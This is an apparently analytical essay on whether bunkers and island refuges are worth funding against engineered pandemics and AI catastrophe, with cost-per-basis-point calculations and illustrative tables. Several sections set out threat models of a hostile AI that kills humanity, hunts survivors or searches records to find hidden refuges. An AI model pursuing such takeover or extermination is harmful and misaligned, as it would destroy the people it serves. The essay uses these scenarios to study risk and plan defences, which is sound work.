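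## What refuges cost, and whether they would survive and matter

Stored food and radios help people who survive an attack, while a refuge is meant for cases in which everyone else dies. Its value in those cases depends on *s*, the chance that the refuge survives the event, and *g*, the chance that its occupants can then rebuild. Cost estimates for refuges differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and *s* and *g* are harder to estimate than the cost.

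### What a refuge would cost

In 2022 Snyder-Beattie and Alley listed refuges among projects to protect humanity from catastrophic pandemics. Teams would take turns living in a bunker, with extensive testing for all kinds of pathogens, so that some people would already be in quarantine whenever an outbreak began. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, estimated that each bunker would cost around $100 million to $300 million if contractors did the work, though he had looked into the question only briefly and had no expertise in logistics.

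*Bioweapons shelter project launch*, an announcement from the same year, also expected a refuge to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The project's founder later estimated a much wider range, $200 million to $20 billion, including about 20 years of operation. He or she based this on a team's specification for an "ultimate bunker" and the costs of comparable projects, a method called reference class forecasting. Another planner at first thought $100 million a year might pay for very good refuges, then concluded that even an adequate one would cost more than $1 billion, mostly for digging and nuclear power plants.

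Protection against a single threat can be far cheaper. The founder of the shelter project has since turned to inflatable plastic rooms. Fans push air in through several filters in a row, and the higher pressure inside keeps germs out. The materials cost less than $10,000 per person, so a hundred places would cost about $1 million. But the room has to stand inside a larger building, because a gust of wind could force particles in, and it needs grid power unless the owner pays extra for solar panels and batteries. It might protect its occupants from a germ, but an attacker could cut it open with a knife. An AI could choose its method of attack, so a refuge against AI would have to withstand many threats and would probably cost closer to the upper end of the range.

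### The price of a basis point

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum turned the range of $200 million to $20 billion into a price per basis point of extinction risk. The calculation covers extinction by a pathogen. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put that risk at 0.01 per cent between 2023 and 2100, and the contributor took the part of it that falls between 2031 and 2050, when the refuge would be running. The refuge is then supposed to halve the risk, at a cost of $398 million:

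0.01% × 21/78 = 0.00269%

0.5 × 0.00269% = 0.1345 basis points

0.1345 ÷ $0.398 billion = 0.338 basis points per billion dollars

A basis point therefore costs about $3 billion. That is well below the $20 billion Open Philanthropy once valued a basis point at, and almost exactly NunoSempere's upper limit on what any approach should cost. It is also about fifty times the cost of a basis point through AI safety research, which the inputs of Denkenberger and colleagues imply is a little under $60 million.

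The $398 million looks low for a range that reaches $20 billion because the cheap cases dominate the average behind it. The calculation treats the ends of the range as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a skewed (lognormal) distribution, with a median of $2 billion and a mean of about $10 billion. It then averages the number of refuges that $1 billion would buy, which is 2.51, or one per $398 million. That method suits a donor who will spend a fixed sum and could buy several refuges if they turned out to be cheap. A donor who commits to building one refuge, whatever the final bill, should use the mean cost of $10 billion, and a basis point then costs about $74 billion.

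The risk estimate matters even more. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at about 0.25 per cent. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. His figure is nearly a hundred times the forum contributor's input, but it seems to cover about 50 years. If the risk is spread evenly, that comes to 0.1 per cent over 20 years. The table gives the price of a basis point at that risk, at the original input, and at 100 times the original input, assuming in each case that the refuge halves the risk.

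| Risk of extinction by pathogen over 20 years | Refuge costs $398 million | Refuge costs $2 billion | Refuge costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00269% (superforecasters) | $3 billion | $15 billion | $74 billion |
| 0.1% (Snyder-Beattie, mirror bacteria) | $80 million | $400 million | $2 billion |
| 0.269% (100 times the superforecasters' figure) | $30 million | $150 million | $740 million |

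If the risk is 100 times higher, the price falls to about $30 million, and a cheap refuge competes with AI safety research. Snyder-Beattie's estimate for all biological catastrophes, 1 to 3 per cent within our lifetimes, would lower the price further. The forum contributor, however, expects the true price to be far above $3 billion. The contributor thinks the superforecasters overestimated the chance of extinction by nuclear war by a factor of a million and probably overestimated the risk from pathogens too.

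Nobody has shown that a refuge would halve the risk, and other defences could reduce the need for one. *The Four Pillars* sets out Snyder-Beattie's later plan to protect whole populations with reusable masks, cleaner buildings and early detection of new pathogens. It estimates that doing this by the end of 2027 would cost less than $1 billion, which might not pay for a single refuge.

The calculation also doesn't cover AI. In the invented example, the chance that an AI kills everyone is 5 per cent (*p* × *e*), almost 2,000 times the superforecasters' figure for pathogens. A refuge that could halve that risk too would be extremely cost-effective at any price in the range, but an AI, unlike a pathogen, can search for refuges.

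### The early case for refuges

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that a disaster might leave a population close to the minimum needed to preserve humanity, in which case a small group with the right supplies could make the difference. He thought that a hundred people could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, and that modern machines would soon break down. He therefore suggested filling a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful.

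Jason Matheny had pointed out a year earlier that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge for surviving a range of possible extinction events. The nearest things were bunkers for government leaders and planned remote vaults for crop seeds. He cited genetic studies suggesting that fewer than a hundred founders populated the Americas and Polynesia, and reasoned that a hundred people could repopulate the Earth. This would take thousands of years, which he considered a small setback compared with extinction.

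Safety engineers put barriers between the parts of a system so that a failure in one part cannot spread, even if they have not foreseen its cause. Karim Jebari (2014) applied this idea to humanity, with a sealed underground refuge and its permanent crew as the barrier. The argument seems to suit AI well, because nobody can list everything an advanced AI might do. But a refuge that protects people from an accident may not protect them from a hostile AI that has studied how to defeat it.

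In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) give the fullest account of what a refuge needs. They say it should be isolated, secret, self-sufficient and always occupied, with enough founders to repopulate the world and with seeds, tools and libraries for rebuilding. Their gold standard is "surface independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which a refuge could achieve underground, underwater or in space. This isolation makes it harder to supply food and remove heat. Stockpiled food takes up much of the space, and growing plants can make the refuge less independent of the surface, so they consider making food by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy. An underground refuge also has to release its heat into rock, groundwater or ice, or it will become too hot for its occupants to survive.

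Space refuges would be so expensive that Baum and colleagues suggest adding them to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway. Snyder-Beattie and Alley would keep the refuge on Earth. The equipment for a self-sustaining Mars settlement, which many people believe would protect humanity from pandemics, would provide almost as much protection on Earth for much less money.

### Too much damage or too little

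The most thorough criticism of these proposals is *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015). Beckstead argued that building a refuge is a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then have advantages that let them help civilization recover when others could not. If any of these is false, there is no special reason to build the refuge.

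Beckstead went through the catastrophes that researchers had proposed and found that most would do too much or too little damage for a refuge to matter. In an "overkill" disaster, such as a physics experiment accident that destroys the planet, the people in the refuge die too. In an "underkill" disaster, such as the largest possible earthquake, so many people and resources remain outside that recovery does not depend on a refuge. He found only two proposed disasters in which the occupants of a refuge might plausibly be the only survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and nuclear weapons built to spread long-lived radioactive cobalt. He doubted that either could kill everyone outside.

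The world already has many accidental refuges. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population, with four and a half months of food. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than a hundred and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and avoid outsiders, who might carry disease. A new refuge adds only what these lack. For example, uncontacted peoples might never rebuild an industrial civilization, and a submarine eventually runs out of food.

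Beckstead thought refuges were more promising for disasters that many people survive at first. If food ran out, a secret, well-stocked refuge might still have supplies after hungry people had emptied every known store. If society collapsed, the refuge's occupants might be the only group that had food, tools and skills in one place and could work together. Even then, he thought farmers, survivalists or an armed group that seized a grain elevator could play much the same role. He guessed that stronger biosecurity, or plans for producing food in a disaster, would improve humanity's chances of recovery more than refuges would.

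He classed runaway AI as overkill, alongside an alien invasion, and his only argument was that such a powerful and hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. This is convincing for an AI that aims to kill everyone and remains able to, but it does not cover an AI that breaks down after its attack or one that would ignore a few people in a remote place.

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green accept that most disasters are too large or too small for refuges to make a difference. But they argue that even a one per cent better chance of survival is worth considering, especially when nobody knows how large a disaster unsafe AI would be. Whether that improvement is worth paying for depends on how much it costs and what happens to the survivors afterwards.

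### An AI that attacks and then fails

Beckstead's second and third conditions correspond roughly to *s* and *g*. After an asteroid impact, *g* depends mainly on skills and supplies, because an asteroid strikes only once. Survivors of an AI catastrophe, however, cannot rebuild until the threat ends. Their prospects are best if the AI releases a pathogen and then stops working.

RAND's researchers thought this could easily happen. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that, once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI could then no longer reach communities that had isolated themselves. A refuge built to keep out pathogens would have a good chance of surviving, and nothing would stop its occupants from coming out.

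The same reasoning implies that if the AI fails before it can reach isolated communities, islanders, submarine crews and uncontacted peoples would survive along with the people in the refuge. Turchin and Green note that American Samoa and New Caledonia kept out the 1918 influenza pandemic by quarantine and had no deaths from it. An AI disaster that spares such groups is a partial loss of control and does not count towards *e*. The refuge might speed up recovery, but Beckstead's objection applies, since it would add a hundred people to many thousands of other survivors.

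A refuge would determine whether humanity survives only if the AI killed everyone outside it and then stopped working. This is unlikely, because finding the last isolated communities would take a long campaign, and an AI that could run one after society had collapsed would be able to operate without people. The death of everyone outside the refuge would therefore be strong evidence that the AI still worked.

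A weapon that needs no follow-up, such as mirror bacteria, would be an exception. The bacteria could persist in soil and dust, infect plants and animals, and reach isolated peoples long after the AI that released them had failed. They might also turn out to be much less dangerous. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10 per cent but probably not more than 80. If the worst happened, people behind good filters could be the last alive, but going outside unprotected might kill them. The designer of the inflatable shelters does not expect people to be able to stay inside until the problem goes away, and sees shelters as a way to buy time while others develop a remedy, but in this scenario no one outside would be left to develop one.

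The AI might also recover before humanity does. Snyder-Beattie mentions that an AI might gamble on devastating humanity with biological weapons, rebuilding "from the ashes", and then attacking again. Matheny estimates that a hundred survivors would need thousands of years to repopulate the planet. An AI that still had a few working robots and a source of power could probably recover much sooner.

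Such an attack would also have to come from an AI that misjudged its dependence on people or did not care about surviving. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving but would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone.

### An AI that ignores small groups

Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might decide that seeking out and killing small groups in remote places would take too many resources, as long as they posed no immediate risk to it. Forecasters make a similar argument in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a question-and-answer page about AI risk.

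Here *s* could be fairly high, at least at first. A village without electricity may be a better place to hide than a bunker, because an AI would have no reason to notice it, while a refuge with a power plant, communications and modern equipment looks more like a military base. Turchin and Green would choose a fertile island thousands of kilometres from large settlements and away from shipping routes, preferably without an airstrip, and with a population of 100 to 1,000. They think only a few of the world's roughly one million islands meet all their requirements.

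Survival in this case does little for recovery. Turchin and Green warn that the AI's assessment of risk might change over time, and rebuilding would be a likely reason for it to change. A hundred people who fish and grow vegetables are harmless to an AI, but a society of ten million with power stations and computers could build a rival AI, so the AI would have good reason to stop the survivors long before they reached that size. As long as the AI keeps power, *g* is close to zero. The refuge has turned extinction into disempowerment, which has no value in the simplest version of the calculation.

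An indifferent AI could also kill the occupants by accident. The industrial expansion Redwood Research describes would eventually reach every island and most bunkers. Even a less extreme environmental change could outlast the occupants' supplies. For example, Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the potent greenhouse gases RAND's team studied stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The private shelters Beckstead surveyed could support people for six months to five years.

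Simpler machines would be less of a problem. Turchin and Green imagine a large army of drones that receives a wrong command or catches a computer virus and attacks people indiscriminately. Islanders with no robots nearby could wait until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. The threat would then be over, and *g* would depend only on the survivors' skills and numbers. But the drones would probably miss many other people too, so this is again a partial loss of control, in which a refuge would make only a small difference.

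### An AI that hunts survivors

If the AI aims to leave nobody alive and stays in power, both *s* and *g* are close to zero. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, writes that even the most luxurious and high-tech bunkers would not help. He recommends a good respirator and a week or two of supplies for less extreme disasters, such as a rogue AI that people eventually contain. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the AI would most likely consume the Earth for its resources, which would leave nowhere to build a refuge.

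Humanity has survived every plague and volcanic eruption so far, which supports the usual argument for expecting survivors, that the last few people are hard to kill. But an attacker, unlike those disasters, could deliberately target survivors. The RAND report itself, as quoted by The Sociable, notes that a pathogen might not need to be more than 99 per cent lethal if an attacker also fired nuclear weapons at any surviving population centres. A large and well-known refuge would be an obvious target.

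One reply in the discussion under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI with lasting control would have billions of years to carry out whatever plan it wanted. The occupants of a refuge would have to avoid being found even once for as long as the AI lasted.

Secrecy is therefore essential, but it conflicts with the rest of the design. During the Cold War the United States built a secret bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, and a journalist later exposed it. A modern refuge would need building contractors, deliveries, medical staff and rotating crews, all of which leave digital records that an AI could search. A sealed refuge must also release heat, which sensors might detect. A refuge could avoid some of these problems by staying small, using little power and keeping its records on paper, but its occupants would have fewer of the tools they need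 for rebuilding.

### Evidence and guesses

The best evidence concerns *s* against a pathogen. Engineers at Los Alamos tested filters in series that had to keep plutonium dust out of the air. About one particle in a trillion got through on average, and about one in ten billion in the worst test. The inflatable shelter would need to let through only one in a hundred trillion to keep the risk of a single infection among four people below 1 per cent over a year, if they were surrounded by very high concentrations of mirror bacteria. Its designer thinks more filters could achieve this, but nobody appears to have tested a complete shelter at that level. A person can live in sterile surroundings for years. *The Four Pillars* gives the example of David Vetter, a boy with a severe immune deficiency who did so for 12 years.

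Part of *g* also has some support. Turchin and Green cite ecological studies suggesting that a population needs at least 50 people in the short term and 500 in the long term to avoid genetic problems, and Matheny's examples suggest that fewer than a hundred founders can be enough. But those founders arrived in living ecosystems with skills they had practised all their lives, and no group of that size has rebuilt an industrial civilization. Beckstead also cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that modern technology depended on particular habits of science and industry and might never have appeared without them.

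We can only guess whether the AI would fail, whether it would ignore a remote group, and how hard it would search. No experiment bears on these questions, and the people who have written about them mostly reason from the goals a very capable AI would have. The next table uses invented numbers to show which guesses matter. It takes the cases in which everyone outside the refuge dies and divides them by what the AI does next.

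| What the AI does | Share of cases | Refuge survives (*s*) | Occupants can rebuild (*g*) | Contribution to *s* × *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 5% | 50% | 40% | 1% |
| Keeps power, ignores small groups | 25% | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Keeps power, hunts survivors | 70% | 0.1% | 1% | Less than 0.001% |

The total is just over 1 per cent, about twice the value in the invented example at the start. About 95 per cent of it comes from cases where the AI fails. Doubling the refuge's chance of surviving an AI that ignores it would add only 0.05 percentage points. If the AI fails in 1 per cent of cases instead of 5, and hunts survivors in the rest, the total falls to a quarter of a per cent. A refuge is therefore worth much more to someone who expects a clumsy AI with a devastating weapon than to someone who expects a highly competent one.

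With the other values from the invented example, a total of 1 per cent means that the refuge saves about four basis points of long-term value if the catastrophe happens while it is operating. Each basis point then costs about $95 million if the refuge costs $398 million, nearly $480 million if it costs $2 billion, and about $2.4 billion if it costs $10 billion. AI safety costs a little under $60 million per basis point. To match that, the $398 million refuge would need an *s* × *g* of about 1.7 per cent, and the $2 billion refuge would need more than 8 per cent. The total in the table could reach 8 per cent only if the AI failed in about 40 per cent of the cases in which it had already killed everyone else.

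A refuge designed for pandemics would protect against both dangers, so the two benefits can be added. If the risk from mirror bacteria is 0.1 per cent over 20 years and the refuge halves it, that saves another four basis points, and the combined cost of a $398 million refuge falls to just under $50 million per basis point. With the superforecasters' figure for pathogens, the refuge saves only about another tenth of a basis point, and nearly all of its value would depend on the guesses about AI.

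## What recovery is worth compared with extinction

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than that between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so killing everyone could prevent almost all of human history.

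He expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the lost happiness of all the people who would never live. Others care less about the sum of happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries.

Parfit's ranking depends on what happens to the surviving 1 per cent. On the earlier scale, with peace at 1 and extinction at 0, the first war leaves a future worth *R · v*, where *R* is the chance of recovery and *v* is the value of what survivors rebuild. If *R · v* is more than a half, going from the first war to extinction loses more than going from peace to the first war, as Parfit thought. In the invented example from the start, *R* is 50 per cent and *v* is 0.8, so *R · v* is 0.4 and the greater loss is from peace to the first war. GCRI, a research institute that studies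 global catastrophes, similarly argues that unless survivors recover fully enough to return to their earlier path, the damage is permanent, and extinction is not in a category of its own.

### Counting present and future lives

Some people believe that nobody is harmed by never being born. For them, extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills, and a refuge that saves a hundred people achieves very little. The table applies this view to the invented example. It adds the assumptions that a partial loss of control would kill two billion people, that the resilience measures would save 5 per cent of them, and that the refuge holds a hundred people.

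| Spending in the invented example | Present lives saved, on average | Long-term value saved |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience measures | 2 million | 8 basis points |
| Refuge | 0.05 | 2 basis points |
| Prevention | 4.4 million | 9.2 basis points |

Resilience measures and prevention do well in both columns. The refuge is worth almost nothing if only present lives count, but it is extremely valuable if future lives count equally. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, by Effective Altruism Forum contributor Arepo, cites estimates that at least 100 trillion people could live before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If the refuge saves two basis points (0.02%) of that future on average, that is 20 billion lives. Even if it were a million times less likely to work, it would still save 20,000 lives on average.

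### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments rarely count future people this way, and Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that they don't need to. They consider a ten-year programme for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the programme would save

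0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000 American lives

on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About four fifths of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction, which makes the benefit more than five times the cost.

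The reduction in risk is their own judgement, but AI safety would pass this test even if it reduced risk far less than its supporters expect. On these figures, removing one basis point of risk is worth about $65 billion to Americans alone. The inputs of Denkenberger and colleagues imply that AI safety research can remove a basis point for a little under $60 million, about a thousandth of that value. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of AI safety, because some of the catastrophes it prevents would leave people alive but disempowered.

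Food measures also pass a cost-benefit test. Saving even 1,000 American lives on average would be worth $7 billion, 70 times the cost of the $100 million programme in the example. A refuge for a hundred people does not pass. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI kills everyone outside, and the refuge always works. It then saves five lives on average, worth $59 million at the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life. That is less than even the lowest cost estimate for a broadly capable refuge. Including the value of the civilization that survivors rebuild adds little if the government discounts future benefits. At 7 per cent a year, a benefit 200 years away keeps about a millionth of its value.

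Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods" because they do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They think governments could still build refuges if citizens were willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice reasoned similarly when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for extensive refuges. Over 20 years, that would come to $33 billion, more than the highest estimate for building and running one refuge.

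People's willingness to pay may depend on how they think about extinction. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when the question supposed that future life would be much better than life today. These answers show that many people can be persuaded to care about recovery, but not that they would pay for it.

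Some refuges also protect many people who are alive now. According to GCRI, Baum and Adams studied China and Australia during the first two years of Covid-19 and found that refuges can protect whole populations and are politically viable. A country that can close its borders to a pathogen could justify the cost by the lives it would save among its own citizens. Closed borders would protect people much less from an AI already running on computers inside the country.

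### Whether survivors would rebuild

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, examined three levels of destruction. She thought extinction within about a generation was "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity died and infrastructure stayed intact, very unlikely if 90 per cent died amid severe damage and a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 people. She guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

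She is optimistic partly because food and other goods already in shops and stores could keep some survivors alive for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers, and she expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills and resources to carry on without modern systems. As evidence against this optimism, she cites European expeditions whose fit, well-supplied members starved in places where local people lived well. Members of the Franklin Expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did.

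She also calculates how unlucky survivors would have to be. Suppose eight million people are left in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%

or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45 per cent, but Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to fail.

This calculation assumes that one group's fate does not affect another's. That is reasonable for droughts and local epidemics, but an AI that hunted survivors could destroy one group after another for the same reason. Her estimates therefore apply best after an AI has failed. They also cover only extinction, and leave out the possibilities that survivors would stagnate, build a permanent dystopia or suffer a second catastrophe.

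The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic about rebuilding. Arepo quotes him as putting the probability of recovering from a collapse at 95 per cent or more with today's natural resources. In a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on MacAskill's work, Haydn Belfield says he reached a similar view in a book chapter on collapse. He considers both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery unlikely.

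In the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives some of the evidence that civilisation could recover. A nuclear war might spare at least 230,000 libraries in countries that have no defence pact with a nuclear power. If 1 per cent of humanity survived, the population would be about as large as it was in 2500 BC. He also reports a colleague's objection that a society reduced to an earlier size may not be as viable as the earlier society was, just as an adult whose weight fell to 20 kilograms would die even though a healthy child may weigh that much.

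Survivors would have less coal that is easy to mine than the first industrial societies had. MacAskill notes that Argentina and Brazil industrialized mainly with hydropower, oil and gas rather than coal, but they could trade with countries that had already industrialized. The climate might also stay warmer for ten thousand years. But he finds that even 15 degrees of warming would not push North America, Europe or China past the temperatures that kill the major food crops, so farming should remain possible somewhere.

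Lost knowledge is a greater danger for a small group. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people gradually lost complex tools and stopped eating fish, and their bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. Eighty million survivors with libraries would be much less likely to forget how to make things than a hundred people leaving a refuge. Even a large population might not industrialize, since people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were not close to industrializing. MacAskill gives this less weight because survivors would know that industry is possible and would probably have instructions. Mokyr's argument about scientific and industrial habits is a reason to be more doubtful that survivors would industrialize again.

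The more likely recovery already is, the less preparedness can add. If *R* is 95 per cent without any preparation, even a perfect programme can raise it by only five percentage points. The invented programme adds the same amount starting from 50 per cent, which should be much easier. MacAskill's figure is probably too high for a loss of control, because the AI might restart.

### Better or worse values

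In the invented example, a recovered civilization has 80 per cent of the value of one that never collapsed. No one has measured this figure, and it could exceed 100 per cent if the survivors built a better society.

There are reasons to expect a recovered civilization to be worse than today's. Leaders who take emergency powers during the collapse may keep them. Low birth rates could also persist among survivors from rich countries, leaving too few people to support an advanced economy. A government determined to raise birth rates might restrict women's freedom. After a near-extinction, the few people in a refuge would pass on their values to everyone who came later, so whoever chose them would have enormous influence.

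Disaster can also improve some people's position. According to *What We Owe the Future*, European wages more than doubled in the century after the Black Death, perhaps because land had become plentiful compared with workers. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Arepo suggests that rebuilt societies might be much more careful with dangerous technology. The models leave out other changes in values, which Arepo considers important but very hard to predict.

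Disempowerment may not be worth exactly zero either, since people might live comfortably under an AI that cared about them a little. If such a future is worth *u*, the average loss from a catastrophe becomes

L = 1 − r · R · v − d · u

In the invented example, *d* is 30 per cent. If *u* is 0.2, the gain from prevention falls from 9.2 to 8.6 basis points. But *u* could also be negative. Arepo points out that a future worse than nothing is a greater loss than extinction. If *u* is −0.5, the gain from prevention is 10.7 basis points.

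The value of a refuge is more sensitive to *u*. The earlier table of what an AI might do after killing everyone else includes a 5 per cent chance that the AI keeps power and the refuge survives because the AI ignores it. If that outcome were worth 0.2 instead of almost nothing, the refuge's total value would more than double. But 0.2 seems hard to defend for a hundred people in hiding, who would be fewer and less comfortable than a population that an AI looked after.

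### Facing the same danger again

A recovered civilization would probably develop AI again. Suppose that every civilization has a probability *p* of an AI catastrophe, that it recovers from one with probability *q*, and that a civilization which avoids the catastrophe has a safe future worth 1. The value *V* of a civilization then includes the value of the one that might replace it:

V = (1 − p) + p · q · V

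which gives

V = (1 − p) / (1 − p · q)

The chance that the loss of control is partial and people then rebuild is *q*, which equals r · R. *V* is the value of a civilization that has just recovered and must face AI again, so it can replace *v* if nothing else about the society has changed. If *p* is 25 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, *V* is 0.75 / 0.975, or 0.77.

| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | *V* if *q* is 10% | *V* if *q* is 50% | *V* if *q* is 90% |
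|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

When *v* was fixed, the probability of catastrophe, *p*, did not affect the choice between prevention and preparedness. If the risk recurs after recovery, *p* matters because a higher *p* lowers the value of recovering. Someone who expects AI to go badly should expect it to go badly the second time as well, and should therefore value preparedness less.

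Survivors might learn from the first catastrophe. If they cut the risk of another AI catastrophe from 25 per cent to 5, a recovered civilization is worth 0.95 instead of 0.77. If they gave up advanced AI permanently, they would eliminate that risk but lose whatever AI could have contributed to their future. Arepo's *Update: an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* separates the present dangerous period from all later ones, so users can give the later ones a different risk.

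But a failure is also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose we think it equally likely that AI is fairly safe, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, or very dangerous, with a 90 per cent chance. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 50 per cent. After one catastrophe, the dangerous case is nine times as likely as the safe one, and the overall chance for the next attempt rises to 82 per cent. Survivors would have to learn a great deal just to bring it back down to 50 per cent.

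Later civilizations may also spend longer in danger because the first one used the easiest resources. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* models the chance of getting through as

(1 − annual risk of collapse)^(years of danger)

The dangerous period begins in 1945, with the first nuclear bombs. If it lasts 120 years and the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, our civilization has 40 years left and a 96 per cent chance of surviving them. A successor civilization that takes 1.4 times as long to develop has an 84 per cent chance of surviving. That chance falls to 62 per cent if it takes four times as long, and to 15 per cent if it takes 16 times as long. In the last case, a collapse removes 84 per cent of humanity's chance of reaching the stars, which is Arepo's measure of success.

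No one knows which multiple is right. Rodriguez and Shulman have suggested informally that rebuilding could be as easy as the first time, or easier, because so much refined material would be left over. Arepo replies that this material would help only once, and that much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years. A reader of the essay objected that its conclusion depends on the numbers, and doubted that collapse is nearly as bad as extinction.

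### Another intelligent species

The forum contributor who estimated that a refuge costs about $3 billion per basis point also doubts that human extinction would always be permanent, because another intelligent species might evolve. Humans appeared about 66 million years after the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The contributor doubles this to allow for further extinctions along the way and assumes that the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. The chance that no such species appears in the billion years the Earth stays habitable is then

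e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.05%

If chimpanzees survived human extinction, the same method would give a much lower figure, because our ancestors separated from theirs only about 5.5 million years ago.

These figures are stated far too confidently, because they are calculated as if the one known success took a typical amount of time. Advanced intelligence may have been an accident that evolution would not repeat, and even the contributor's estimate ignores the fact that anyone making it must live on a planet where such intelligence evolved. A new species might also have values we would dislike. But if a successor has any value, extinction from a pathogen is less bad than extinction from an AI that stays in power, since the AI would not let another species take control. This is a reason to prioritise preventing AI catastrophes over preventing pandemics.

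The chance that another intelligent species would evolve after human extinction also weakens the case for a refuge against AI. Such a refuge is most useful if an AI kills everyone outside and then fails, which would leave no AI to stop a successor species from evolving. If the successor would be worth half as much as a recovered human civilization, the refuge loses half its value in those cases. A weapon that also killed most animals, as mirror bacteria might, would make a successor less likely and restore some of the refuge's value.

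### How long the future might last

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the belief that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. He argues that people who think the risk is high should also expect the future to be short.

In his simplest model, every century is worth the same amount, *C*, and has the same chance of extinction, *h*. The expected value of the future is

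C × (1 − h) / h

or four centuries' worth if the risk is 20 per cent, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose a programme removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by f · h, and surviving secures this century and those that may follow, which together are worth C / h. The gain is therefore f · C. Halving the risk for one century is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1.

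Assuming that civilization becomes more valuable over time raises the value of reducing extinction risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century is proportional to its number, counting from this one, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If the value grows with the square of the number, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries. With a risk of only 0.2 per cent, these figures rise to 50 and almost 50,000 centuries, so people who think extinction is unlikely have the stronger case for an enormous future.

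The usual reply is that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and the risk will later fall. Thorstad agrees that this could justify the high valuations, but only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts for 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century.

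Thorstad is not convinced by the reasons people give for expecting such a fall in risk. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad answers that even a fully united world would have at most about 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk as a large country has now, far short of the improvement needed. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame technology, and that it assumes societies will spend the right amount.

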